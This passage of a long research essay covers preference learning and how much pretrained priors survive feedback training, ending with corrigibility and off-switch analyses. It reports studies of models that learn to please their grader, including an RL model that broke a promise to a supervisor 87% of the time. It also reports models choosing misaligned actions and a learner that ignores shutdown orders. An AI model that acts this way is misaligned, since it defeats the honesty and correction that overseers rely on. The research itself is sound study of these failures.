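This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because complexity depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the reasonable account is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as contrived, but a model trained on human writing may be fairly close to one. "She was tired and took the wrong train" takes few words, while describing someone who systematically pursues the opposite of what she wants takes many.

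They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about people's rewards or planners, which it can't get from observation. They note that people often agree about when somebody has acted irrationally, and infer that people must share such assumptions.

### Which errors an inference survives

In practice, developers choose a planner in advance and accept that it will be somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are harmless when the learner has unlimited data. By their weaker standard, an error is harmless if the inferred reward function has the same best policies as the true one. Their stricter standard requires both functions to rank all policies in the same order.

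They examined three common planners. An optimal person always takes a best action, and a Boltzmann-rational person usually does. Under maximal causal entropy, a person balances getting reward against keeping their behaviour random, and α is the weight on randomness.

| Planner the learner assumes | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
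| Optimal | None | None; the choices don't determine the ranking even without errors |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | A wrong β |
| Maximal causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong α |

The Boltzmann assumption therefore works under fairly loose conditions. If someone takes the best of three trains 60% of the time, it doesn't matter how the other 40% is divided between the other two, provided she takes each of them sometimes. The assumption fails when a bias makes a worse option the most frequent choice. For example, a traveller may be tired so often that she usually takes whichever train the screen lists first, even when another is better.

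None of these planners tolerates an error in the discount rate (how much less a reward counts for each step of delay) or in the learner's account of what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that even a small error in either can do large damage. In 2023 they had presumed that the damage would be small and left the question for later. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale where 0 means the same ranking of policies and 1 means opposite rewards. However small the error in the discount rate, they could not guarantee a distance below 0.5. At that distance, the two standardised reward functions, pictured as arrows, point 60 degrees apart.

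For example, an investment might cost 99 today and return 100 tomorrow. At a discount factor of 0.99, it is worth −99 + 0.99 × 100 = 0, so a Boltzmann-rational person accepts it half the time. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.98 would explain her indifference by inferring that the return is worth 99 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 101 to her. Combined with the correct discount factor, that value would make the investment worth about 1 instead of 0. The error grows with the size of the return. If the return is a million, an error of only 0.0001 in the discount factor misvalues the investment by about 100, which may exceed everything else she cares about that day. Education and saving have roughly this form, with a large cost now and a large benefit later that nearly cancel.

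Skalse and Abate also proved that, for any planner that responds continuously to rewards, almost opposite reward functions can produce almost identical behaviour. With β = 1, someone who values one train 0.01 more than another takes it 50.25% of the time, while someone with the reverse preference takes it 49.75% of the time. An observer would typically need about 60,000 choices to tell the two people apart with odds of 20 to 1.

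These are worst cases, and some matter less than the distance indicates. The traveller who slightly prefers one train loses very little if a system books the other, but she counts as completely misread because the measure ignores how strong a preference is. Skalse and Abate accept that a weaker measure might allow some guarantees.

Prior knowledge might also help. For example, if only a single event ever earns a reward, the discount rate no longer affects which policies are best, so an error in it does no harm. More generally, suppose the true reward function has a 95% chance of being in some set, the learner always picks from that set, and the planner's errors are harmless within it. Skalse and Abate show that the learner then gets an equivalent reward function with probability at least 95%.

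A pretrained model could in principle supply such a set by marking some motives as likely and others as absurd. But the guarantee holds only if the true reward function is probably in the set, and Skalse and Abate warn that this isn't straightforward to ensure. They also assume that a true reward function exists. Their results show how a learner can go wrong when only its planner is false. A learner whose reward functions are also all false is no better protected.

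### Options the person never considered

Mistakes about which options a person considered can be harmless or disastrous, depending on which options the learner gets wrong. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy wrapping, even though a cheaper packet with more peanuts is beside it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

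They simulated a person demonstrating routes across a grid containing lava, and a robot with its own list of the routes she could have shown. The table gives the robot's regret, which is how much worse it did than it would have with the correct list, averaged over 24 trials of each kind. A negative figure means the robot did better with the wrong list.

| Where the best route is | The robot's list | Average regret |
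|---|---|---|
| On both lists | Leaves out some of her options | 0.04 |
| On both lists | Adds options she doesn't have | −0.04 |
| On both lists | Does both | −0.001 |
| Only on the robot's list | Adds options she doesn't have | 0.228 |
| Only on the robot's list | Does both | 2.059 |

When the best route was on both lists, she would choose it from either, and the mistakes roughly cancelled out. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is exactly zero if the person would choose the same option from either list and each pair of lists is as likely as the same pair swapped. Any harm from mistaking one list for the other is then offset by an equal benefit from the reverse mistake.

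The worst results came when the person's choice was the worst option on the robot's list of what she could have done. Suppose her only routes cross 9 or 10 squares of lava, and she takes the one with 9, but the robot's list has routes that cross 3, 5 and 9. With β = 1 and a value of plus or minus 1 per square, the robot's odds shift by about 450 to 1 towards the hypothesis that she likes lava. With the correct list, they would shift by 2.7 to 1 towards the hypothesis that she dislikes it.

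Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err on the side of assuming too many options, since this makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. Their peanut example shows the limits of that advice. The robot assumes too many options, the shopper effectively has only one, and the robot learns the reverse of what she wants. In most trials of every kind, though, the mistake was too small to change what the robot did. They also drew the lists of options at random instead of modelling real habits of attention. In one experiment with a more realistic bias, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the robot's regret was 0.666.

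### Language models as a source of assumptions

Stuart Russell questioned whether the impossibility result matters in practice. He argued that it would be ridiculous to suppose that Garry Kasparov, who won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, had been trying to lose and failed. Armstrong, in *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences*, replied that he had tried to lose to his young daughter at chess and sometimes failed. People can tell the two cases apart because they know what prize money and children mean to a player.

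Armstrong proposed that language models could supply this knowledge, since they were trained on many descriptions of people explaining one another. He told GPT-3 that Kasparov had made a weak queen move against Deep Blue with $700,000 at stake, and it answered that Kasparov definitely wanted to win. When he changed the opponent to Kasparov's young daughter, it answered that he probably cared more about encouraging her than about winning.

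These informal trials are now mainly of historical interest, and they don't show what an imitation-trained model can do. A reader who repeated them got the same sensible answers from a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback, but the original base model gave a wide range of creative and unhelpful ones. The moral-judgement experiments of Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that newer base models may have the knowledge even when their direct answers don't show it, but judging an act differs from working out what someone was trying to do. The flight experiments of Qiu, Sha and colleagues come closer to testing that. In those experiments, the untrained models guessed common tastes well but learned little from an individual's choices.

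The proposal gets around the impossibility result without refuting it. Statements about goals are also behaviour, so an anti-rational person could say "I want to win" for anti-rational reasons. Using a language model's interpretation of Kasparov means accepting that people's explanations of one another are mostly right. This is a normative assumption, though far more plausible than most. But the model will also have learned the explanations that people commonly get wrong. If most observers mistakenly think that Bob smokes because he likes it, a good imitator will tend to give the same explanation.

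Armstrong adds that the model works only with text. A system that aims at "human flourishing" needs to interpret those words as people do, even in situations nobody has described. One participant in the discussion thought that capable models would do this. Another replied that a system with goals phrased in words has an incentive to reinterpret them in ways that are easier to satisfy, much as an optimiser exploits errors in a reward model.

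Another suggestion was to describe candidate goals, ask the model how someone with each goal would behave, and keep the goals that best predict what the actual person did. The model may be better at this than at inferring a goal from an action, because text describes actions more reliably than motives. This is ordinary inference over goals that can be put into words, and the participant who proposed it doubted that anyone's true reward function is one of them.

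### Modelling what an evaluator believed

A learner can also make better use of a person's feedback if it knows what that person thought had happened. In a well-known experiment, a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball, and people watching on video approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. A system that knew of their mistake could infer that they approved of grasping, not hovering.

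*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) turns this idea into a theory. Its belief model contains a set of features, how strongly each feature is present in anything the AI system might do, how strongly the evaluator believes it is present given what she sees, and the values she might attach to each feature. The true value of a behaviour is the sum of each feature's true strength times its value to her. Her feedback is the same sum, but with the believed strengths.

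Suppose she gives working code 1 point and takes off 4 for a security flaw. She sees three working programs. The first has no flaw and gets 1. The second has a flaw she misses, so it also gets 1. The third has a flaw she notices, so it gets −3. If a learner assumes she noticed every flaw, a least-squares fit averages the second and third scores and puts the penalty for a flaw at 2. A learner given her actual beliefs finds the correct penalty of 4. Without the third program, her feedback would leave the penalty undetermined.

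Nobody has a full list of the features a real evaluator uses, so Lang and Forré require less than the true belief model. One belief model *covers* another if, for every assignment of values in the second, the first has an assignment that gives all behaviour the same value and all observations the same feedback. For instance, the evaluator might think in terms of "sound code", while another model has separate features for "works" and "has a flaw". That model covers hers if her idea of soundness is a weighted sum of the two features, both in the programs themselves and in her beliefs about them.

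The guarantee also requires the covering model to be complete, meaning that any two assignments that agree on all feedback also agree on the value of all behaviour. If a complete model covers the evaluator's true model, every assignment that reproduces her feedback gives the correct value to everything the AI system might do, including behaviour she would misjudge.

The theorem still assumes that the evaluator has settled values that are a weighted sum of features, and that the covering model can represent those values and her feedback exactly. This is easier to satisfy than having a correct list of her concepts, but a class that covers her true model is still well specified in the respect that matters for the guarantee. The theorem doesn't apply if her values are unsettled or depend on something the features can't express. Lang and Forré leave approximate covering and non-linear values to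 future work.

Lang and Forré suggest building the covering model from a pretrained one. Its internal activity would supply the features, since researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to simple weighted sums of that activity. To represent the evaluator's beliefs, developers could prompt the model to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier and less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part. When an evaluator only lacks information, a simpler method is to show the model exactly what she saw while it learns from her feedback. They also warn that if she only compares pairs of outputs, as in most training on feedback, the guarantee typically fails for the internal activity of real models.

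### Evidence that would settle the question

Both sides expect lower log loss on ordinary text, so it wouldn't show which is right. A useful test would involve situations in which two accounts of the same past behaviour lead to different predictions. Researchers could show the shopper the cheaper peanuts, tell the woman about the café's opening hours, or offer the person with the boring task a short cut. If a base model given only their earlier behaviour predicted which of them would now choose differently, it would have distinguished a missed option or a false belief from a real preference. If it predicted that they would all carry on as before, that would support Steinhardt and Evans's worry.

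Belief models allow more direct tests. Lang and Forré propose simulating evaluators whose features and beliefs researchers know, so they can calculate in advance what the feedback leaves undetermined and then check what a learner infers. Researchers could also use sparse autoencoders, which extract interpretable features from a model's internal activity, to test whether a model prompted to think like an evaluator stops representing what she would miss. If the features still represented the security flaw she overlooked as clearly as they did without the prompt, the prompt would have failed to reproduce her beliefs.

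Bob's habits fit both theories, so choosing between them takes a different kind of evidence. Researchers could follow people like him for years and compare a model's early account of what they valued with what they endorsed later, after taking advice or living for a while without cigarettes. The most informative cases would be those that most observers had guessed wrong, because a model couldn't get them right by repeating the popular explanation. Consistent success in such cases would be strong evidence that pretraining had captured more than habits and common opinion. It would persuade only those who accept, as most people do, that experience and reflection usually bring people closer to what they want. Anyone who doubted this could interpret each later endorsement as another mistake.

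## How much of the pretrained prior later feedback removes

The quality of the pretrained prior would hardly matter if later training on human judgements corrected everything pretraining got wrong. Under Bayesian updating, relevant evidence soon overturns a strong prior, but feedback never changes the odds between hypotheses that make the same predictions about all of it. Several research groups have measured how much later feedback changes the pretrained prior in real models.

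### Two families of reward models

Christian and colleagues tested whether differences like the one in their "Love" and "Freedom" example are systematic. They took ten leading open reward models from a public leaderboard, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. They asked each model for the best or the worst thing in the world, in 54 different wordings, and ranked words from a dictionary compiled by psychologists by the scores the model gave them. The dictionary separates "agency" words, about individual achievement (success, skills, freedom), from "communion" words, about relationships (love, family, friends).

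When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The two groups' averages were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d). The Llama-based models favored agency words only relative to the Gemma-based models. Their ten highest-scoring answers in the shared vocabulary included, on average, 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, compared with 5 and none for the Gemma-based models.

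The reversal matters because a model that simply scored certain words highly would do so whatever the question. A second dictionary, with five moral dimensions, gave a less clear result. For good things, the Llama-based models favoured words about authority and fairness, and the Gemma-based models favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. Only the difference in care clearly reversed for bad things. The differences in authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, which looks more like a preference for certain words than a value.

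Christian and colleagues found the same split between agency and communion in the probabilities that small Gemma and Llama language models, including versions with only pretraining, give to these words. They also inverted the formula for penalised training to find the reward that would turn any one language model into another. Up to a constant, this reward is λ times the log of the ratio of the two models' probabilities. They weighted it towards words that at least one of the models would produce. With this weighting, the reward for turning Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" in all 21 pairings of models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the difference mostly grew with model size.

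Pretraining can therefore influence an assistant twice, through the policy's starting point and through the reward model. Suppose a base model favours "Freedom" over "Love" by 1 nat, and a reward model built from it scores "Freedom" half a point higher. With a KL penalty of λ = 0.5, training raises the probability of choosing "Freedom" over "Love" from 73% to 88%. Changing the penalty would change the relative weight of the two influences, but both would still favour "Freedom".

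### Identical feedback, different starting points

To see how much of the difference feedback removes, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, using the same comparisons and settings for both. Both models had already gone through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer users, so the experiment measures what a further round of feedback removes after earlier rounds may already have removed some of the difference.

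With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed only until about step 4,000 of 9,578. Both models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based one raised its score for "choice" and lowered it for "neighbors", while the Llama-based one raised its score for "marriages" and lowered it for "accuracy". The comparisons evidently contained some information about how to score such words, although nobody had collected them for that purpose.

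Runs with more data ended with smaller gaps, and reducing the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons. A third reward model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one and still differed from the other two after that many comparisons. Another research group's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models still had a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. That group's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its leanings too.

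Christian and colleagues acknowledge that they studied mostly one-word answers, trained only small models and followed only two dimensions of value through training. An earlier search for longer high-scoring answers found similar patterns, but a high score for "freedom" is still weak evidence of how an assistant would advise someone choosing between taking a job abroad and caring for a sick parent.

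Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, studied a choice closer to everyday advice. In their scenario, a friend has baked a cake, which the speaker privately rates from one to five stars. The language model picks what the speaker would say from eight remarks, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". In a psychological theory of politeness, speakers choose their words to inform, to make the listener feel good, and to appear to balance those two aims in a certain way. The researchers used a model's answers to estimate how much weight it gave each aim.

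A Qwen model and a Llama model were each trained on two collections of feedback with two methods, for eight runs in total. PPO trains the policy on a reward model's scores, while Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains it on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Training on feedback chosen for truthfulness and instruction-following led to more weight on informing, and training on feedback chosen for harmlessness led to more weight on the listener's feelings. But Qwen ended with more weight on informing than Llama for every pairing of feedback and method.

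The measure of how informative the speaker wants to seem, where 1 is the maximum, was a partial exception. PPO brought every combination of model and feedback to about 0.7, whereas under DPO Qwen went almost to 1 and Llama stayed more balanced. Each run made only one pass through the feedback, and both models again started from instruction-tuned versions. Murthy and colleagues also acknowledge that the three aims may not be the best description of a language model, in which case the estimated weights are only the closest fit among models that are all false.

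### Changing what the model reads first

Llama, Gemma and Qwen differ in many ways besides their training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the text by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behave badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

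The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions with two possible actions for an AI assistant. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' specification or to the assistant's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any feedback. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

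| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then received identical further training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. A difference of 25 percentage points remained on the first set. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

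After feedback, the model that had read the added documents about misaligned AI throughout pretraining made fewer misaligned choices than the one that had read only ordinary text, so the feedback more than cancelled the documents' effect. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear picture of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But when they added such documents only near the end of pretraining, some of the increase in misalignment remained after feedback.

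Feedback might still be able to remove what causes the 34%. The safety examples in the feedback mostly concerned toxic language and dangerous requests from users, whereas the test questions concerned deception and the pursuit of power by the assistant itself. Tice and colleagues say this mismatch is why the best-behaved model became slightly worse during the later training. They also had only one training run for each kind of text, and they didn't use the reinforcement learning that leading developers now apply.

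### What targeted training outvotes

Suppose the prior odds for one leaning over another are 1,000 to 1, and each relevant comparison shifts the log odds by 1 nat toward the other. Seven relevant comparisons are enough to overturn the prior. But if only one comparison in 1,000 is relevant, the developer has to collect 7,000. Ordinary feedback about recipes and code may contain very few comparisons relevant to love and freedom, which would help explain why so much feedback was needed.

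Training aimed at a known fault does better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training for open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each group of agents worked on one of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each attempt could train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and the agents could not copy answers from a stronger model. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and the reported methods largely preserved general ability.

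Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed for these corrections, 74% trained the model on its own outputs, and almost all the methods for sycophancy trained a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The small models could already produce the better answers, and training made those answers more frequent, which is about as close as practice comes to Bayesian reweighting.

The training reduced these failures but did not eliminate them. In two runs on sycophancy with all the agents' usual resources, the best method closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. In a separate study, another AI agent wrote training data for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version had an alignment score of 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full training.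 A published open recipe uses about 300,000 preference pairs, but it is meant to address much more than these ten failures.

Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also found that improving a model on a single test didn't generalise, so agents can reliably reduce a failure only once it has been measured in several ways. That is feasible for sycophancy, where most people agree about what counts as a failure, but much harder for the balance between agency and communion, where there is no agreed right answer to train towards.

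### Values that the feedback never mentions

A value can also change when no feedback addresses it. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four Olmo and Qwen base models on one value at a time from the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. After each run, they measured the model's adherence to 66 values in situations where two of them conflict. Their score is the share of the remaining gap to full adherence that training closed. If a model acted considerately in 60% of the relevant conflicts before training on honesty alone and 70% after, honesty training would score 0.25 for consideration.

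They then tried to predict these side effects in advance. For each value, they recorded the difference in a model's internal activity between replies that followed the value and replies that went against it. Values with similar differences tended to rise and fall together, with a rank correlation of 0.45 between similarity and side effect. Any symmetrical measure could reach at most about 0.89. Comparing the values' written descriptions instead gave a correlation of only 0.05, so such a comparison reveals almost nothing about whether training on one value affects another.

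In the candid-replies example, feedback about contracts changes a learner's expectations about poems only if its hypotheses connect the two. In a neural network, pretraining supplies many of these connections, so it affects what the model learns from feedback as well as where it starts. These connections can spread good behaviour, but they can also do harm. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

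The pattern of similarities between values was much the same in all the models Liu and colleagues studied, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is compatible with what Christian and colleagues found, because two models can both treat love and friendship as related and still differ in how highly they rank them. But Liu and colleagues didn't study Llama or Gemma, and a correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation in side effects unexplained.

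### What training on rewards introduced

An optimiser can exploit errors in a reward, as Cohen and colleagues argued. Training on such a reward may also teach a model to aim for high scores from the grader, the process that evaluates its outputs. As long as those scores are right, the model behaves just like one that does what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on synthetic documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Each copy then got a programming task that it needed a certain editing tool to finish, but it had to promise a supervisor not to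 use that tool. They did this with models from an early and a late stage of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model was very honest or very dishonest depending on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in choices with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 tests, the model became more likely during training to follow the grader over users, company leadership or the law. Its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The increase was smaller on two of the four main programming tests, where it was uncertain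 for some conflicts. The researchers considered several other explanations, such as later models absorbing the documents better, and concluded that none accounted for the change.

As with the sincere author and the pretender, Bayes' rule favours whichever policy earns approval more often, so even a slightly unreliable grader shifts the odds towards the wrong policy. Suppose the policy that does what developers want passes 99% of tasks, because the grader wrongly fails the rest, and the policy that tries to satisfy the grader passes all of them. Conditioning on 1,000 passes in a row multiplies the odds for the second policy by about 23,000, and further feedback from the same grader would increase them more.

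These results come from an experimental run without the safety training that developers normally add. The run also relied largely on automatic grading rather than people's opinions of replies. But people make mistakes too, and the same arithmetic applies to any judge whose errors a model can learn to predict.

### A method that misreads honest feedback

Training can introduce errors even with unlimited feedback from people with settled preferences. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show how this happens with DPO in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. DPO treats λ × log [policy(x) ÷ base(x)] as the policy's implicit reward for a reply x, and adjusts the policy until these rewards predict people's comparisons through the Bradley-Terry formula. If the policy could give any probability to any reply, the result would match that of training a reward model first and then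 a policy. In a real network, the same parameters affect many replies, so the implicit rewards can't take every possible combination of values.

Their example has three replies, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The base model gives each reply a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter, θ, which makes their probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The first reply is more likely than the third only if θ is positive, but then the second reply, which is the best, is less likely than the third. With λ = 1, the implicit rewards are θ, −θ and 0, up to a constant, so no value of θ makes them match the true rewards.

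When annotators almost always compare the first reply with the third, they prefer the first 73% of the time, which DPO can match exactly with θ = 1. The table shows the resulting policy and the policies that other mixtures of comparisons produce.

| Training | First reply (reward 1) | Second reply (reward 2) | Third reply (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.00 |
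| DPO, nearly all comparisons between first and third | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% | 0.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of all three comparisons | 20.5% | 48.1% | 31.4% | 1.17 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between first and second | 18.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 1.20 |
| Two stages, with the correct rewards | 9.1% | 66.4% | 24.5% | 1.42 |

In the second row, training on accurate feedback has made the policy worse than the base model, and it now favours the first reply even though people prefer the second. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO selects the implicit reward whose comparison probabilities have the smallest KL divergence from the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it. The choice of comparisons therefore helps determine which false hypothesis DPO selects, as the share of contracts and poems did for candid replies.

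The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the reward of each reply in the training data. A penalty confines the offsets to patterns that wouldn't change the policy two-stage training would choose. In the example, AuxDPO can split the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 into rewards the policy can express (−0.5, 0.5 and 0) and offsets (1.5, 1.5 and 0). Together these fit every comparison exactly, so the policy no longer depends on which pairs annotators compared. AuxDPO gives the best reply a probability of 50.6%, as in the fourth row. This is still lower than under two-stage training at λ = 1, because the guarantee holds only when λ is large and the policy stays close to the base model.

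In tests on three models, AuxDPO consistently did better than DPO. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters correctly answered 25% of a set of difficult exam questions before training on general preference data, 27% after training with DPO, and 39% after training with AuxDPO. On a separate set of preferences, DPO reduced the smallest model's accuracy by 8% and AuxDPO raised it by 18%.

AuxDPO makes up for a policy that is too limited to express the true reward, but it still assumes that a true reward exists and that people's comparisons follow it through the Bradley-Terry formula. If people's values are unsettled, or their mistakes don't fit that formula, no hypothesis in AuxDPO's enlarged class is true either.

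### Where the Bayesian reading is only an analogy

Korbak and colleagues' formula for the best policy is exactly Bayesian once the reward is fixed. The terms "prior" and "evidence" describe the rest of the training process only loosely, and some of the results don't fit those terms.

Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whatever the order of independent observations, but the models of Tice and colleagues were sensitive to order. One was trained on documents about aligned AI only in the last 1% of its pretraining. After feedback, its rate of misaligned choices was within about two percentage points of the rate for a model trained on over ten times as many of these documents, spread throughout pretraining. Recent text seems to have more influence, which gives feedback an advantage because it comes last. It also means that later training on something else could weaken the effect of the feedback.

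A Bayesian learner's log odds keep moving at the same average rate as long as comparisons favour one hypothesis over another. In the run with 77,000 comparisons, however, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models stopped closing before either had gone through the data once. The way the optimiser adjusts a network could produce such a plateau, even if the remaining comparisons still contained relevant information.

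A false hypothesis class could also produce a lasting gap. Two learners with the same class but different priors normally end up agreeing, because both settle on the same closest hypothesis. If their classes differ and are both false, they may never agree. In the candid-replies example, a learner that had ruled out 0.5 settled on 0.8, and no number of shared verdicts would make it agree with a learner that hadn't.

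Llama and Gemma have different architectures and represent text differently. Christian and colleagues also trained them by adding a small number of adjustable weights and leaving the originals fixed, so each reward model could learn only functions fairly close to its starting point. The apparent persistence of the prior may therefore be partly a difference in which functions the two models could learn. The gaps were smaller in runs with more data, which suggests that the evidence was gradually overriding the prior, but the gap that remained with Qwen could have either cause. More comparisons on the disputed value would correct a bad prior, but if no function the model can learn matches what people want, a developer would need a different base model or training that can change more of the current one.

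## Whether a learner with only false hypotheses keeps accepting correction

More comparisons or a different base model can help only if developers can still change the system. They can during training, because the optimiser adjusts a model's parameters regardless of what the model would choose. But an agent working on a task may be able to ignore an instruction to stop or prevent people from giving one. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. One proposal is to get corrigibility from value learning itself, because a learner that is unsure what someone wants has a reason to let that person overrule it.

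### Why an unsure learner defers

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering an action whose value to a person is U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. She knows U. The robot has only a probability distribution over U, but its goal is to make U as high as possible.

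Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth 10 with probability 60% and −10 with probability 40%. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. If the robot waits, a rational person allows the action only when it is good for her, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The gain comes from the information in her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action's value could be either positive or negative.

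If she chooses wrongly 10% of the time, waiting is still worth 5. But a robot that is 95% sure the action is good expects 9 from acting and only 8.5 from waiting. With equal stakes on both sides, the robot waits only if it thinks it is more likely to be wrong than she is. Acting without waiting is sometimes the right policy. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

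The incentive shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident. If its belief about U is a bell curve with mean 1 and the person is rational, waiting gains 0.40 over acting at once when the standard deviation is 2, but only 0.004 when it is 0.5. A very small chance of human error is enough to cancel the smaller gain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

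### Orders the learner cannot explain

In the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty is given at the start. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), the robot also learns from orders. At each step a person orders an action, and the robot treats the order as evidence about how much she values different features of the outcome. It then takes the action it estimates is best for her, even if she ordered a different one. If its posterior is right, the robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and any gain comes from disobeying her mistaken orders.

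A missing feature can reverse this result. Suppose the traveller can take a cheap fast train, an expensive slow one, or one halfway between them on both price and speed. Only the middle train has tables, so she orders that one. No weighting of price and speed makes the middle train strictly better than both of the others, so a learner that models only those two features will override her, although she has made no mistake.

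In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be but still did better than those that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few. This favours using a pretrained model as a source of hypotheses, since it could suggest tables and many other features.

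### A sign error in the reward formula

The guarantee in Milli and colleagues' paper requires the right posterior. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen without it. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows.)

In Carey's game, a learner chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. The person knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. With probability 0.9, the programmers give the learner the correct formula. With probability 0.1, they make a sign error, and the learner believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, or either 2 or 54. The learner doesn't know that its formula might be wrong.

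A faulty learner takes the risky action no matter what the person orders, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. In the 5% of cases where the formula is wrong and θ is 1, the risky action loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. No other case can yield more than 2, so the expected value is at most 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, however well the person plays.

Carey then adds a shutdown option, worth 0, after the learner has started on the risky action but before the loss occurs. This doesn't help, because the faulty learner thinks that continuing is worth 2 or 54 and concludes that the person has made a mistake. It is uncertain about θ, but it needs to learn the formula, and it gives the correct one a probability of zero.

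A small prior on the truth would have been enough to make the faulty learner shut down. Suppose it gave the correct formula a 10% chance and thought the person issued a mistaken shutdown order at most 1% of the time. A shutdown order would then be strong evidence for the correct formula with θ = 1. Even if the learner ignored her earlier orders, it would expect to lose about 38 by continuing.

### Shutdown that does not depend on the learner's beliefs

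Programmers could hard-code the learner to obey shutdown orders instead of relying on it to see why it should stop. The person can then order the safe action first, and order shutdown if the learner reaches the point where it can be switched off. A learner with the correct formula takes the safe action, for a value of 1. A faulty one starts on the risky action and the person shuts it down, for a value of 0. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

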